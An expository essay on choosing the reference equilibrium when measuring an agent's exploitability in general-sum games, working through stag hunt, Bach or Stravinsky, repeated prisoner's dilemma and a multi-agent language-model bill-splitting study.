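# Choosing the reference equilibrium when exploitability is measured as loss against an equilibrium payoff

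## Games with several equilibria, and exploitability in zero-sum games

An agent's exploitability measures how much it can lose because of the way it plays. The loss is usually measured against the agent's payoff in an equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing only its own play. In two-player zero-sum games such as chess or two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the choice of equilibrium doesn't affect the measure, because a player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium.

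Most interactions involve some common interest. Two firms that agree on a technical standard both gain, even if each would have preferred its own, and both lose if they never agree. Games like this tend to have several equilibria with different payoffs, so anyone who scores an agent against an equilibrium has to choose one first, and the score depends on that choice. Plausible choices include the equilibrium with the highest total welfare, the least risky one to aim for, the worst one for the agent, and the one players expect each other to choose.

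### The basic terms

A game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. The payoff measures how much the player values the outcome, and players try to maximize its expected value. A pure strategy is a definite plan of action, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as a coin flip between two moves.

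A best response to a partner's strategy is a strategy that does at least as well against it as any other, where "partner" means any other player, friendly or not. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response to everyone else. Every finite game has at least one if players may randomize over their strategies. In a zero-sum game the players' payoffs always add up to zero, though any other constant would make no strategic difference. A general-sum game has no such restriction, so players may have interests in common. *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen, 2023), a thesis on when agents that train against copies of themselves still perform well against players they haven't trained with, sets out these standard definitions formally.

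A player gets its equilibrium payoff when its partner also plays its equilibrium strategy. A more cautious player might consider what each strategy earns against an adversarial partner, which plays whatever lowers the player's payoff most, even if its own payoff falls too. This is the strategy's guaranteed payoff, and the highest guaranteed payoff among the player's strategies is the player's security value. Tennenholtz (2011), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, calls this the safety-level value and recommends it to agent designers because other agents may malfunction or not be rational. It is also easy to compute, since it depends only on the player's own payoffs.

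In every equilibrium, a player's payoff is at least its security value. The player's equilibrium strategy is a best response, so it earns at least as much as the strategy that guarantees the security value would.

### Why zero-sum games need no reference

Take a two-player zero-sum game with two equilibria, $(s_1, s_2)$ and $(t_1, t_2)$, and write $u$ for player 1's payoff. Player 2's payoff is $-u$. So when $s_2$ is a best response to $s_1$, it is also the strategy that pushes $u$ as low as possible against $s_1$, and any replacement for it leaves player 1 with at least as much. One such replacement is $t_2$. And because $t_1$ is a best response to $t_2$, player 1 would do no worse by switching to $t_1$. Together:

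$$u(s_1, s_2) \le u(s_1, t_2) \le u(t_1, t_2)$$

The same argument with the names swapped gives the opposite inequality, so the two equilibria pay player 1 the same.

Since $s_2$ minimizes player 1's payoff against $s_1$, a player who uses $s_1$ earns at least the equilibrium payoff against any opponent. No other strategy guarantees more, because player 2 could respond with $s_2$, and $s_1$ is a best response to $s_2$. The equilibrium payoff is therefore also player 1's security value, and it is called the value of the game. The result goes back to John von Neumann's 1928 work.

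Exploitability in a zero-sum game is the value of the game minus the agent's guaranteed payoff. Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, has value 0. An agent that always plays rock loses 1 per round to a partner that plays paper, so its exploitability is 1. An agent that plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses a quarter per round on average to the same partner. An agent that plays each move a third of the time loses nothing on average to any partner. This measure doesn't require choosing a reference equilibrium. It also doesn't require assuming what kind of partner the agent faces, because a partner that wants to hurt the agent and one that wants to win play the same way.

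The argument works only for two players. MacQueen shows that being zero-sum means little with more players, because any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if you add a bystander who makes no decisions and receives minus the sum of the other payoffs. The two original players face the same problem as before, so if the original game had several equilibria, the new one does too.

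The result that all equilibria give a player the same payoff requires the players' payoffs to sum to a constant, not just the incentives of a zero-sum game. Adding a bonus to the row player's payoff that depends only on the column player's move changes no best response, so the equilibria stay the same, but their payoffs may no longer be equal. MacQueen gives an example of a game that is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game but has two equilibria with different payoffs for the row player.

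### What goes wrong in general-sum games

The first inequality fails in general-sum games because player 2's best response maximises player 2's own payoff, which may be good or bad for player 1. Two equilibria can therefore have different payoffs, and player 1 can get less than its equilibrium payoff when it plays with a different partner.

MacQueen and Wright give a simple example in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Two players each choose *a* or *b*, and both get 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the row player learned *a* in self-play and the column player learned *b* in self-play, each has an equilibrium strategy, but both get 0 when they play each other. MacQueen and Wright call this shortfall vulnerability, which they define as an agent's payoff in training minus its worst payoff over some set of new partners.

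Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) point out in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* that when players follow different equilibria, both can even end up below their security values. In the matching game, each player could have secured one half by flipping a coin.

The guarantee can fail even when a game has only one equilibrium. Tennenholtz discusses a two-by-two game due to the game theorist Robert Aumann. If the row player goes top, it gets 2 when the column player goes left and 4 when the column player goes right; if it goes bottom, it gets 6 or 0. The column player gets 6 or 2 against top, and 0 or 4 against bottom. In the only equilibrium, both players mix evenly and each expects 3. The row player's security value is also 3, but to secure it the row player has to go top with probability three-quarters. The even mix guarantees it only 2, its average payoff against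 a column player who always goes right. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote Aumann as saying of games of this type that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies".

A unique equilibrium settles what to compare an agent with, but it does not make the equilibrium strategy safe. When a game has several equilibria, it is also unclear which one to use for the comparison. In *CoopEval*, a benchmark of how language models behave in social dilemmas, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the view that general-sum games have no independent metric of performance, and they score each model relative to a population of other models. Scoring against an equilibrium payoff instead requires choosing an equilibrium.

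### Three running games

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose to hunt either a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, because one who switches to hare gets 3 instead of 4. It is also an equilibrium for both to hunt hare, because one who switches to stag gets 0 instead of 2. In a third equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 2/3. Against such a partner, hunting stag earns an average of 4 × 2/3 = 8/3 and hunting hare earns 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 8/3, so neither hunter gains by switching.

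Hunting hare earns at least 2 whatever the partner does, and no strategy earns more than 2 against a partner who hunts hare, so the security value is 2. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but agents don't always reach it. Tewolde and colleagues ran a stag hunt as a baseline, and two of their six models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly struggled to find the better equilibrium.

In the second game, the players disagree about which equilibrium is better. It is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

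| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players choosing B is an equilibrium, and so is both choosing S. The row player prefers the first and the column player prefers the second. Stastny and colleagues call a game like this a bargaining problem because it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off.

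There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which the row player chooses B with probability 2/3 and the column player chooses it with probability 1/3. They attend the same concert with probability 4/9, and their expected payoffs are 4/3 and 2/3. Each player does worse than at either pure equilibrium.

Those low payoffs are the players' security values. Tennenholtz proves that in every game where a player gets *a* for matching on one option, *c* for matching on the other, and nothing for failing to match, the mixed equilibrium payoff and the security value are both *ac*/(*a* + *c*). Here that is 4/3 for the row player and 2/3 for the column player. The strategies differ, however. The row player has to choose B one time in three to guarantee 4/3, while its equilibrium strategy chooses B two times in three and guarantees only 2/3. The column player's equilibrium strategy guarantees 1/3, also half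 of its security value.

Tennenholtz extends the equality to all non-degenerate two-by-two games in which the security strategy is mixed. In the stag hunt, the security strategy is the pure strategy of hunting hare, and the mixed equilibrium payoff is well above the security value.

The last game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues use.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
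|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has a single equilibrium when played once, since defecting earns 1 more whatever the partner does. Tewolde and colleagues have the players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, which makes five rounds on average. The random ending matters because if the players knew which round was last, both would defect in it, which would remove any reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Each player's overall payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs in each round, with weight 0.2 × 0.8^(*t*−1) on round *t*.

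Permanent defection by both players is still an equilibrium, with an average payoff of 1 each. Reciprocal cooperation, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then always defects, is another equilibrium and gives each player 2. A player who defects first gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, which is less than 2. The break-even continuation probability is one half. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the same threshold for its own example of a prisoner's dilemma. The security value is 1, because a player can guarantee at least 1 by always defecting, and a partner who always defects can hold the player to 1.

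Many other equilibria exist. According to the folk theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than their security values is the payoff of some equilibrium if the players give enough weight to future rounds. With these numbers and a continuation probability close enough to 1, a player's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 1 to just short of 2.5.

| Game | Equilibrium | Payoffs | Guaranteed payoffs of the equilibrium strategies | Security values |
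|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both stag | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| | Mixed | 8/3, 8/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 2, 2 |
| | Both hare | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Both B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| | Both S | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| | Mixed | 4/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3 | 4/3, 2/3 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Reciprocal cooperation | 2, 2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |
| | Permanent defection | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

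The strategies guarantee the equilibrium payoff in only two of the eight rows, permanent defection and both players choosing hare, and those are the lowest-payoff equilibria of their games. Reciprocal cooperation comes fairly close. It is exposed only in the first round, when a partner who defects from the start leaves it with 0 before it begins to defect as well.

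## Exploitability as loss against an equilibrium payoff

If an agent always hunts hare in the stag hunt, its partner will also hunt hare, whether the partner wants to maximize its own payoff or minimize the agent's. The agent earns 2 in either case. Its loss is 2 when measured against the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag and the agent earns 4, but zero when measured against the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

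Write $e$ for the reference equilibrium, $s$ for the agent's strategy, $t$ for its partner's strategy and $u$ for the payoff to the agent's side of the game. The agent's equilibrium-relative exploitability, or loss for short, is

$$L = u(e) - u(s, t)$$

The first term is the reference payoff, and the second is the agent's payoff against a stated partner. In a two-player zero-sum game with an adversarial partner, the formula reduces to the usual definition of exploitability, as in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022).

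Outside zero-sum games, the word "exploitability" can mean something else. According to a footnote in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), researchers have traditionally defined it only for two-player zero-sum games. The paper uses the word for a score of how closely a whole combination of strategies approximates a Nash equilibrium. Two hunters who both go for hare are at an equilibrium, and so are two who both go for stag, so both pairs get the same score.

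MacQueen and Wright's vulnerability measure is closer to the formula, and it lets the analyst limit the new partners, for instance to strategies that self-play could have produced. But it calculates loss relative to the agent's payoff in training, which need not be an equilibrium payoff and can differ between agents.

### Two kinds of partner

The partner in the formula may be adversarial, or it may be best-responding, meaning that it maximises its own payoff given the agent's strategy. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) tests its agents against both kinds. Its example game, which shows the difference well, is rock-paper-scissors with two more moves, Spock and lizard. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, but each pair of different moves also either adds 0.5 to both players' payoffs or subtracts 0.5 from both, depending on the pair. In the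 only equilibrium, each player picks each move a fifth of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.

Suppose the agent always plays Spock. Paper and lizard both beat it. Paper gives the partner 1.5 and the agent −0.5, while lizard gives the partner 0.5 and the agent −1.5. A best-responding partner therefore plays paper, and the agent's loss is 0.5. An adversarial partner plays lizard, accepting a payoff 1 lower to raise the agent's loss to 1.5.

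Against an adversarial partner, the loss is never negative, because the agent gets at most its security value and every equilibrium gives it at least that much. Against a best-responding partner, the loss can be negative. In the stag hunt, for example, if the reference is the equilibrium in which both hunt hare, an agent that always hunts stag has a loss of −2, because its partner also hunts stag and the agent gets 4 instead of the equilibrium payoff of 2.

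It would be easy to blame the low reference for that, but the loss can be negative even when a game has only one equilibrium to choose. Tennenholtz gives this example for a different purpose:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100, 100 | 40, 210 |
| **Bottom** | 60, 200 | 50, 90 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player goes top half the time, the column player goes left a fifth of the time, and the row player expects 52. If the row player always goes bottom, a best-responding column player goes left, which gives it 200 rather than 90. The row player then earns 60, so its loss is −8. Always going bottom isn't part of any equilibrium, since the row player would rather go top once the column player goes left. The row player still gains from it because the column player takes that strategy as fixed and adapts to it, which makes the row player a Stackelberg leader.

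Damer and Gini built a method on this advantage. In their five-move game, the method finds a strategy that plays Spock 60% of the time and scissors 40%. This strategy earns 0.7 against a best-responding partner, so its loss is −0.7. But it is not safe, because an adversarial partner can play Spock and reduce its payoff to −0.6, a loss of 0.6.

The 0.7 also depends on how a tie is broken. Against the 60–40 mix, rock and paper each give the partner 0.3, but the agent gets 0.7 if the partner plays rock and −0.1 if it plays paper. The problem is minor here, because the agent could play Spock slightly less often to make the partner prefer rock, and would lose almost nothing by doing so. It is more serious in the stag hunt. An agent that hunts stag with probability 2/3, as in the mixed equilibrium, makes its partner indifferent between stag and hare, but earns 11/3 if the partner hunts stag and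 2/3 if the partner hunts hare. A score against a best-responding partner therefore needs a rule for ties.

One partner cares only about harming the agent, the other doesn't care about the agent at all, and both are assumed to know exactly how it plays. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) defines an equilibrium between these extremes, in which a player tries to hurt the other with a small probability ε and otherwise best responds. In the stag hunt, an agent that always hunts stag earns an average of 4(1 − ε) with such a partner, and one that always hunts hare earns 2. Always hunting stag earns more as long as ε is below one half. Which agent has the smaller loss thus depends on how hostile the partner is, not on the reference.

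### What a change of reference does

Let $e$ and $e'$ be two equilibria of the same game. Because the reference payoff doesn't depend on the agent, an agent's loss against $e'$ minus its loss against $e$ is

$$[u(e') - u(s,t)] - [u(e) - u(s,t)] = u(e') - u(e)$$

Changing the reference equilibrium changes the loss of every agent in a given game and role by the same amount, whatever its strategy, so the agents' ranking stays the same. Against an adversarial partner, if the reference is the stag equilibrium, an agent that always hunts stag has a loss of 4 and one that always hunts hare has a loss of 2. If the reference is the hare equilibrium, the losses are 2 and 0. The agent that hunts hare has the lower loss by 2 in both cases.

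Shifting the reference payoff can change whether an algorithm is judged to do well. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, describe two regret measures for algorithms that learn over many rounds. Both add up the shortfall from a fixed payoff, and an algorithm does well if this total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Safety regret uses the security value as the fixed payoff. Individual rational regret uses the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values.

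With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, the fixed payoff is 1 for safety regret and 2 for individual rational regret. Two copies of an agent that always defects earn 1 each per round, so they pass on safety regret, which stays at 0, but fail on individual rational regret, which grows by 1 every round.

The argument holds only if every agent faces the same reference and the same partner, and the loss remains a plain difference. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

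Dividing the loss by the reference payoff makes games with different stakes easier to compare, and Tennenholtz's comparison is also a ratio, of an equilibrium payoff to a guaranteed one. Within one game and role, dividing by a positive reference preserves the agents' ranking, while a negative reference reverses it and a reference of zero makes the ratio undefined. In an average over several games, the reference also determines each game's weight, so choosing a different one can change the ranking. Without the division, changing the reference shifts every agent's average by the same constant, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

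Some scorers may also prefer to count negative losses as zero, reasoning that nobody has exploited an agent that beats its reference. With a best-responding partner and the hare equilibrium as reference, this changes the loss for always hunting stag from −2 to 0, which ties it with always hunting hare. The number of tied agents depends on the reference. When scores are averaged over several games, counting negative losses as zero can also change how the agents rank.

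Vulnerability, as MacQueen and Wright define it, measures each agent against its own reference. An agent that learned to hunt hare with copies of itself has a vulnerability of 0, because it earned 2 in training and can't earn less than 2 afterwards. The measure doesn't count the 2 the agent missed by never learning to hunt stag. That suits their question of whether performance in training carries over to new partners, but it makes the scores of separately trained agents hard to compare.

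The partner might also change with the reference. If an analyst pairs each agent with a partner who plays the other side of the reference equilibrium, such as a stag hunter for the stag equilibrium, changing the reference changes both the agents' payoffs and the payoff they are compared with, which may change the agents' order.

### The loss no strategy can avoid

Write $V$ for the security value and $g(s)$ for the guaranteed payoff of the agent's strategy. Against an adversarial partner the loss splits into two parts:

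$$L = [u(e) - V] + [V - g(s)]$$

Neither bracket can be negative. The first depends only on the game and the reference, so no agent can avoid that loss. The second depends on the agent but not on the reference, and it is zero when the agent plays a strategy that guarantees the security value.

Earlier work on safe play in effect limits the second bracket. Damer and Gini call a strategy *r*-safe if its worst-case payoff is within *r* of the security value (their "safety value"), the amount a player can guarantee itself. The idea comes from zero-sum games, where the benchmark is the value of the game, and they extended it to general-sum games by using the security value instead. In the formula above, a strategy is *r*-safe if its loss exceeds the unavoidable loss by at most *r*, which can be checked without choosing an equilibrium.

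For each equilibrium of the running games, the table gives the unavoidable loss and the loss of an agent that plays its side of that equilibrium against an adversarial partner.

| Game and role | Reference equilibrium | Reference payoff | Security value | Unavoidable loss | Loss of the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, either player | Both stag | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Mixed | 8/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
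| | Both hare | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, row player | Both B | 4 | 4/3 | 8/3 | 4 |
| | Both S | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| | Mixed | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Bach or Stravinsky, column player | Both B | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| | Both S | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| | Mixed | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, either player | Reciprocal cooperation | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| | Permanent defection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

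The unavoidable loss rises one for one with the reference payoff, so even a player's most careful strategy looks worse when the reference equilibrium is better for that player. If the reference equilibrium in Bach or Stravinsky is both players choosing B, the unavoidable loss is 8/3 for the row player and 1/3 for the column player. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players can sustain average payoffs up to just short of 2.5, so the unavoidable loss can be anything from 0 to just short of 1.5.

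The partner doesn't need to know the agent's strategy to impose this loss. Hargreaves Heap and Seven show that each player in a two-player game has a fixed strategy that limits the other to at most its lowest equilibrium payoff, whatever the other does. In Bach or Stravinsky, if the column player picks B one time in three, the row player averages 4/3 from either choice.

Two rows of the table, the one where both players hunt hare and the one for permanent defection, have zeros in both of the last columns. *Arbitrage Pricing of Multi-person Game Contingent Claims* (2014) calls these optimal equilibria, in which each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that player at least the equilibrium payoff whatever the others do.

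Choosing a reference equilibrium with a lower payoff can't always bring the unavoidable loss to zero. In Tennenholtz's game with the payoff of 210, the only equilibrium gives the row player 52, but the row player can guarantee at most 50, by always playing bottom. The unavoidable loss is therefore 2. The equilibrium strategy guarantees only 45, for a loss of 7.

The unavoidable loss can also hide the differences between agents. Damer and Gini describe games in which the opponent has a punishing move that gives the agent a bad outcome regardless of what it does. Suppose the partner in the stag hunt could also burn down the forest, leaving both players with −10. No sensible partner would do it, and the equilibria stay the same. But every strategy now guarantees exactly −10, so every agent has a loss of 14 against the stag equilibrium and 12 against the hare equilibrium, and the measure no longer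 distinguishes a careful agent from a reckless one. Damer and Gini don't use *r*-safe strategies in such games for the same reason, since the limit on risk doesn't exclude any strategy.

The criteria of Powers and Shoham, which DiGiovanni and Zell review, don't hold an agent with an adversarial partner to an equilibrium payoff. They require a learning algorithm to earn roughly its security value against any opponent, and roughly the payoff of its worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium only when it plays a copy of itself. The case for keeping the equilibrium reference is that the unavoidable loss measures how much a player stands to lose if a partner it was counting on turns hostile. But this loss depends on the situation rather than the agent, and a single total doesn't separate it from the loss due to the agent.

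### When there are several partners

With more than two players, a player's opponents can together do damage that none of them would do alone. MacQueen and Wright give a three-player example. Player 0 can relax or defend, and players 1 and 2 can each attack player 0 or attack each other. In one equilibrium, player 0 relaxes, the other two attack each other, and everyone gets 0. If only one of them switched to attacking player 0, it would gain β from player 0 and lose β to the other attacker, so neither has a reason to switch. If both switch, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. Player 0 could have guaranteed itself 0 by defending, so the unavoidable loss is 0 and all of the 2β comes from its choice to relax.

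### A measured case: splitting the bill

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into groups of five to play six games. In one of them, the diner's dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each diner's payoff is the worth of its own dish minus its share of the bill. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five order cheap they get 3.00 each, and if all five order expensive they get 2.00 each. Switching from cheap to expensive always gains a diner 3.80, because the dish is worth 5 more and the diner's share of the bill rises by only 1.20. The only equilibrium of a single round is therefore that everyone orders expensive.

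In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced their intended orders to the group one after another, and then chose their actual orders in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had ordered and earned, and rated how much they trusted each of the others. These ratings went into the prompt for the next round. Each group played 10 rounds, and Shi and colleagues ran 20 independent trials of each condition.

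A single Llama-4-Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents earned an average of 0.82 a round when it announced first, while the GPT agents earned 2.37 each. Llama's loss against the one-round equilibrium payoff was 1.18. When it announced last, after hearing all the others, it earned only 0.23. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 announcing first and −0.10 announcing last. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models used announcements, since Llama tended to order cheap when the others announced cheap, and the others ordered expensive anyway.

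The averages also let us estimate how often that happened. Each cheap order raises the group's total payoff by 1, and the total in the first condition was about 10.3, compared with 10 if everyone had ordered expensive. This works out to Llama ordering cheap in roughly 3 rounds out of 10 and the GPT agents almost never. Ordering expensive every time is the most harmful thing the others can do to Llama, so the GPT agents were very close to adversarial partners, although ordering expensive is also the best response in a single round.

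An agent that always orders expensive gets at least 2.00 a round, and no strategy guarantees more. The security value is therefore 2.00, the same as the one-round equilibrium payoff, so Llama could have avoided its entire loss of 1.18.

The diners met ten times, however, and repetition can add equilibria. If they had known that the tenth round was the last, repetition wouldn't have added any new outcome, because cooperation would have unravelled backwards from the last round, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

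But the prompts that Shi and colleagues published never mention the number of rounds, so the agents could reasonably have expected the dinners to continue. Suppose each diner orders the cheap dish until somebody orders the expensive one, and always orders the expensive dish after that. A diner who deviates first gets 6.80 once and 2.00 in each later round, instead of 3.00 in every round. These strategies form an equilibrium if the diners put the chance of another round at 19/24 (about 79%) or higher. With that equilibrium as the reference, Llama's loss is 2.18, of which 1.00 is unavoidable.

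Less equal equilibria can make the measured loss even larger. If one diner orders expensive in five rounds out of six and the other four always order cheap, the first averages 6.17 and the others 2.00. By the folk theorem, patient enough diners can sustain nearly this outcome, and Llama's loss against the version that favours it would be about 5.35. The avoidable part of the loss is 1.18 whichever of these equilibria is the reference, provided the GPT agents count as adversarial.

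The result doesn't carry over to every mixed group. When Shi and colleagues placed two Llama agents among three GPT agents, the Llamas averaged 4.38 and finished 2.85 ahead of the GPT agents, so the Llamas' loss against the reference of 2.00 was −2.38. Shi and colleagues report this reversal only in an appendix, and their main text focuses on the group with a single Llama.

Five Llama agents playing together earned 2.99 a round, almost exactly the all-cheap payoff, but this is probably not evidence for the cooperative equilibrium. When a lone GPT agent joined four Llamas and announced last, it earned 6.31 a round, close to the 6.80 that a diner gets for ordering expensive while everyone else orders cheap, so the Llamas did little to punish it. A fifth Llama would have earned less than half as much in the same seat. Since a player in that group could gain so much by playing differently, the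 five Llamas were not at an equilibrium, and their 2.99 can't serve as a reference payoff.

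## Taking the equilibrium with the highest welfare

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects never earns less than its security value of 1, so it has no loss when permanent defection is the reference equilibrium. But a partner that would have cooperated with a more cooperative agent defects too, and both earn 1 when they could have earned 2. With reciprocal cooperation as the reference, the agent has a loss of 1. The main argument for choosing the equilibrium with the highest welfare is that the loss then includes what the agent failed to gain from cooperation.

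Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argues that the common test of whether a learning algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium may not mean much, because many equilibria have low welfare. He would rather ask whether the algorithm converges to a Pareto-optimal outcome, and suggests the equilibrium with the highest welfare as a stricter alternative. He adds that any such result depends on the opponent, because no algorithm can reach a cooperative outcome with a partner that always defects.

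With reciprocal cooperation as the reference, agents get credit for cooperating only when their partners are willing to cooperate as well. Against an adversarial partner, an agent that always defects has an unavoidable loss of 1, while one that cooperates reciprocally has a loss of 1.2 and so looks worse. Against a best-responding partner, the defector still loses 1 and the reciprocal cooperator loses nothing.

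For a fixed game, role and partner, the choice of reference changes what a loss of 0 means but not how agents rank. If the reference is the highest-welfare equilibrium, a loss of 0 means that the agent earned the payoff its role gets in that equilibrium. This is a demanding standard, and the equilibrium can be hard to find in a large game.

### Four welfare functions

A welfare function scores an outcome from all players' payoffs. There are several reasonable ones, and Stastny and colleagues list four. Here $x$ and $y$ are the players' payoffs, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their disagreement values, which they get if they fail to agree. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the disagreement values are both 0, the payoff for going to different concerts. The table shows the best outcome under each function if the players can toss a coin that both of them see.

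| Welfare function | What it maximizes | Best outcome | Payoffs | Unaffected by rescaling one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | $x + y$ | Both B | 4, 1 | No |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of $x - d_1$ and $y - d_2$ | Both S | 2, 2 | No |
| Nash | $(x - d_1)(y - d_2)$ | Fair coin flip between the two | 3, 1.5 | Yes |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | The fraction of its largest possible gain that each player gets, kept equal | Fair coin flip between the two | 3, 1.5 | Yes |

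If the coin sends both players to B with probability $p$, they expect $2 + 2p$ and $2 - p$. The product of these payoffs is $4 + 2p - 2p^2$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$, a fair coin flip. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in this game is also a fair coin flip, because the most the players could gain is 4 and 2, and the flip gives each of them three-quarters of their maximum.

Following the coin is a correlated equilibrium, because the players act on a shared signal and neither wants to go to the other concert alone. Players who meet repeatedly could take turns instead. If they meet once and have no shared signal, the Nash product can't be used to choose between the two pure equilibria, because it is 4 at both.

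The reference payoffs for the row and column players are therefore (4, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 1.5). At the coin flip, the row player's unavoidable loss is 5/3, between the 8/3 and 2/3 of the two pure equilibria. The choice of welfare function makes no difference in the stag hunt, where all four are highest at the equilibrium in which both players hunt stag, or in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where all four are highest at the equilibrium in which both cooperate in every round.

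Welfare functions rule out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues compare two equilibria with payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). They require a welfare function to be impartial, which means swapping the players' payoffs doesn't change the score. (1, 11) must then score the same as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players. So no impartial function that scores Pareto improvements higher can rank (1, 11) above (15, 10). This argument doesn't settle the choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), since neither is better for both players even after a swap.

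### Rescaling one player's payoffs

A player's payoffs represent its preferences over outcomes and over gambles between outcomes. Multiplying all of them by 3 doesn't change any of its choices, so the game is strategically the same. If the column player's payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky are tripled, both choosing B gives (4, 3) and both choosing S gives (2, 6). The sum is now 7 for B and 8 for S, so the utilitarian choice changes from B to S. The egalitarian choice also changes, from both choosing S to a weighted coin flip that has both choose B with probability 4/5 and S otherwise, which gives each player an expected payoff of 3.6.

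This changes the row player's score even though its own payoffs are unchanged. Its utilitarian reference payoff falls from 4 to 2, so its loss falls by 2 whatever it plays. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are still the fair coin flip.

The case for the sum or the minimum assumes that a unit of payoff means the same for both players. That might be reasonable if payoffs are amounts of money and the evaluator cares about money, but it is hard to defend when the two agents' payoffs come from separately designed reward functions.

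The welfare functions whose choice of equilibrium doesn't change when payoffs are rescaled also have drawbacks. Stastny and colleagues note that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can change when an option that nobody would choose is removed. The Nash and utilitarian solutions can both leave a player worse off after some outcome improves. Suppose the column player's payoff when both choose S rises from 2 to 4. S now has the higher total payoff, 6 to 5, so the row player's reference payoff falls from 4 to 2, which makes its score look better.

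### The egalitarian benchmark in repeated games

Researchers have used the egalitarian solution as a target for learning algorithms in repeated games. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) defines safety regret and individual rational regret, the two measures from DiGiovanni and Zell's survey, for players who have to learn the average payoffs of their game from noisy results.

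Tossou and colleagues use the players' security values as the disagreement values, and when several outcomes tie on the smaller gain, they pick the one where the other player gains most. This makes the payoffs unique, which is one reason they chose it. In Bach or Stravinsky, the security values are 4/3 and 2/3. If the players choose B together in 2 rounds out of 9 and S in the rest, each gains 10/9 over its security value, and their average payoffs are 22/9 and 16/9. The egalitarian payoffs were (2, 2) when measured from 0, so the result depends on the baseline as well as the welfare function.

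Tossou and colleagues give an example of why they don't use the sum of payoffs. Each player can cooperate or defect, and each gets 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only the row player defects, it gets 1.8 and the column player gets 0. If only the column player defects, it gets 1.8 and the row player gets 0.1. The sum is highest in this last case, but the row player could guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting.

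Requiring an equilibrium rules out outcomes that give a player less than its security value, but it doesn't help the row player much. With patient players, the equilibria with the highest total payoff give the row player barely more than 0.3 and the column player almost 1.59. The row player's loss against such a reference would barely reflect missed cooperation. Under the egalitarian solution, the players instead split the rounds almost evenly between the two lopsided outcomes and get about 0.93 each (Tossou and colleagues give 0.92).

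The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each payoff, plans as if the highest values were true, and narrows the ranges as it observes more results. After $T$ rounds against a copy of itself, its total shortfall from the egalitarian payoff is at most of order $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can guarantee a smaller order. The average loss per round therefore falls roughly as $T^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

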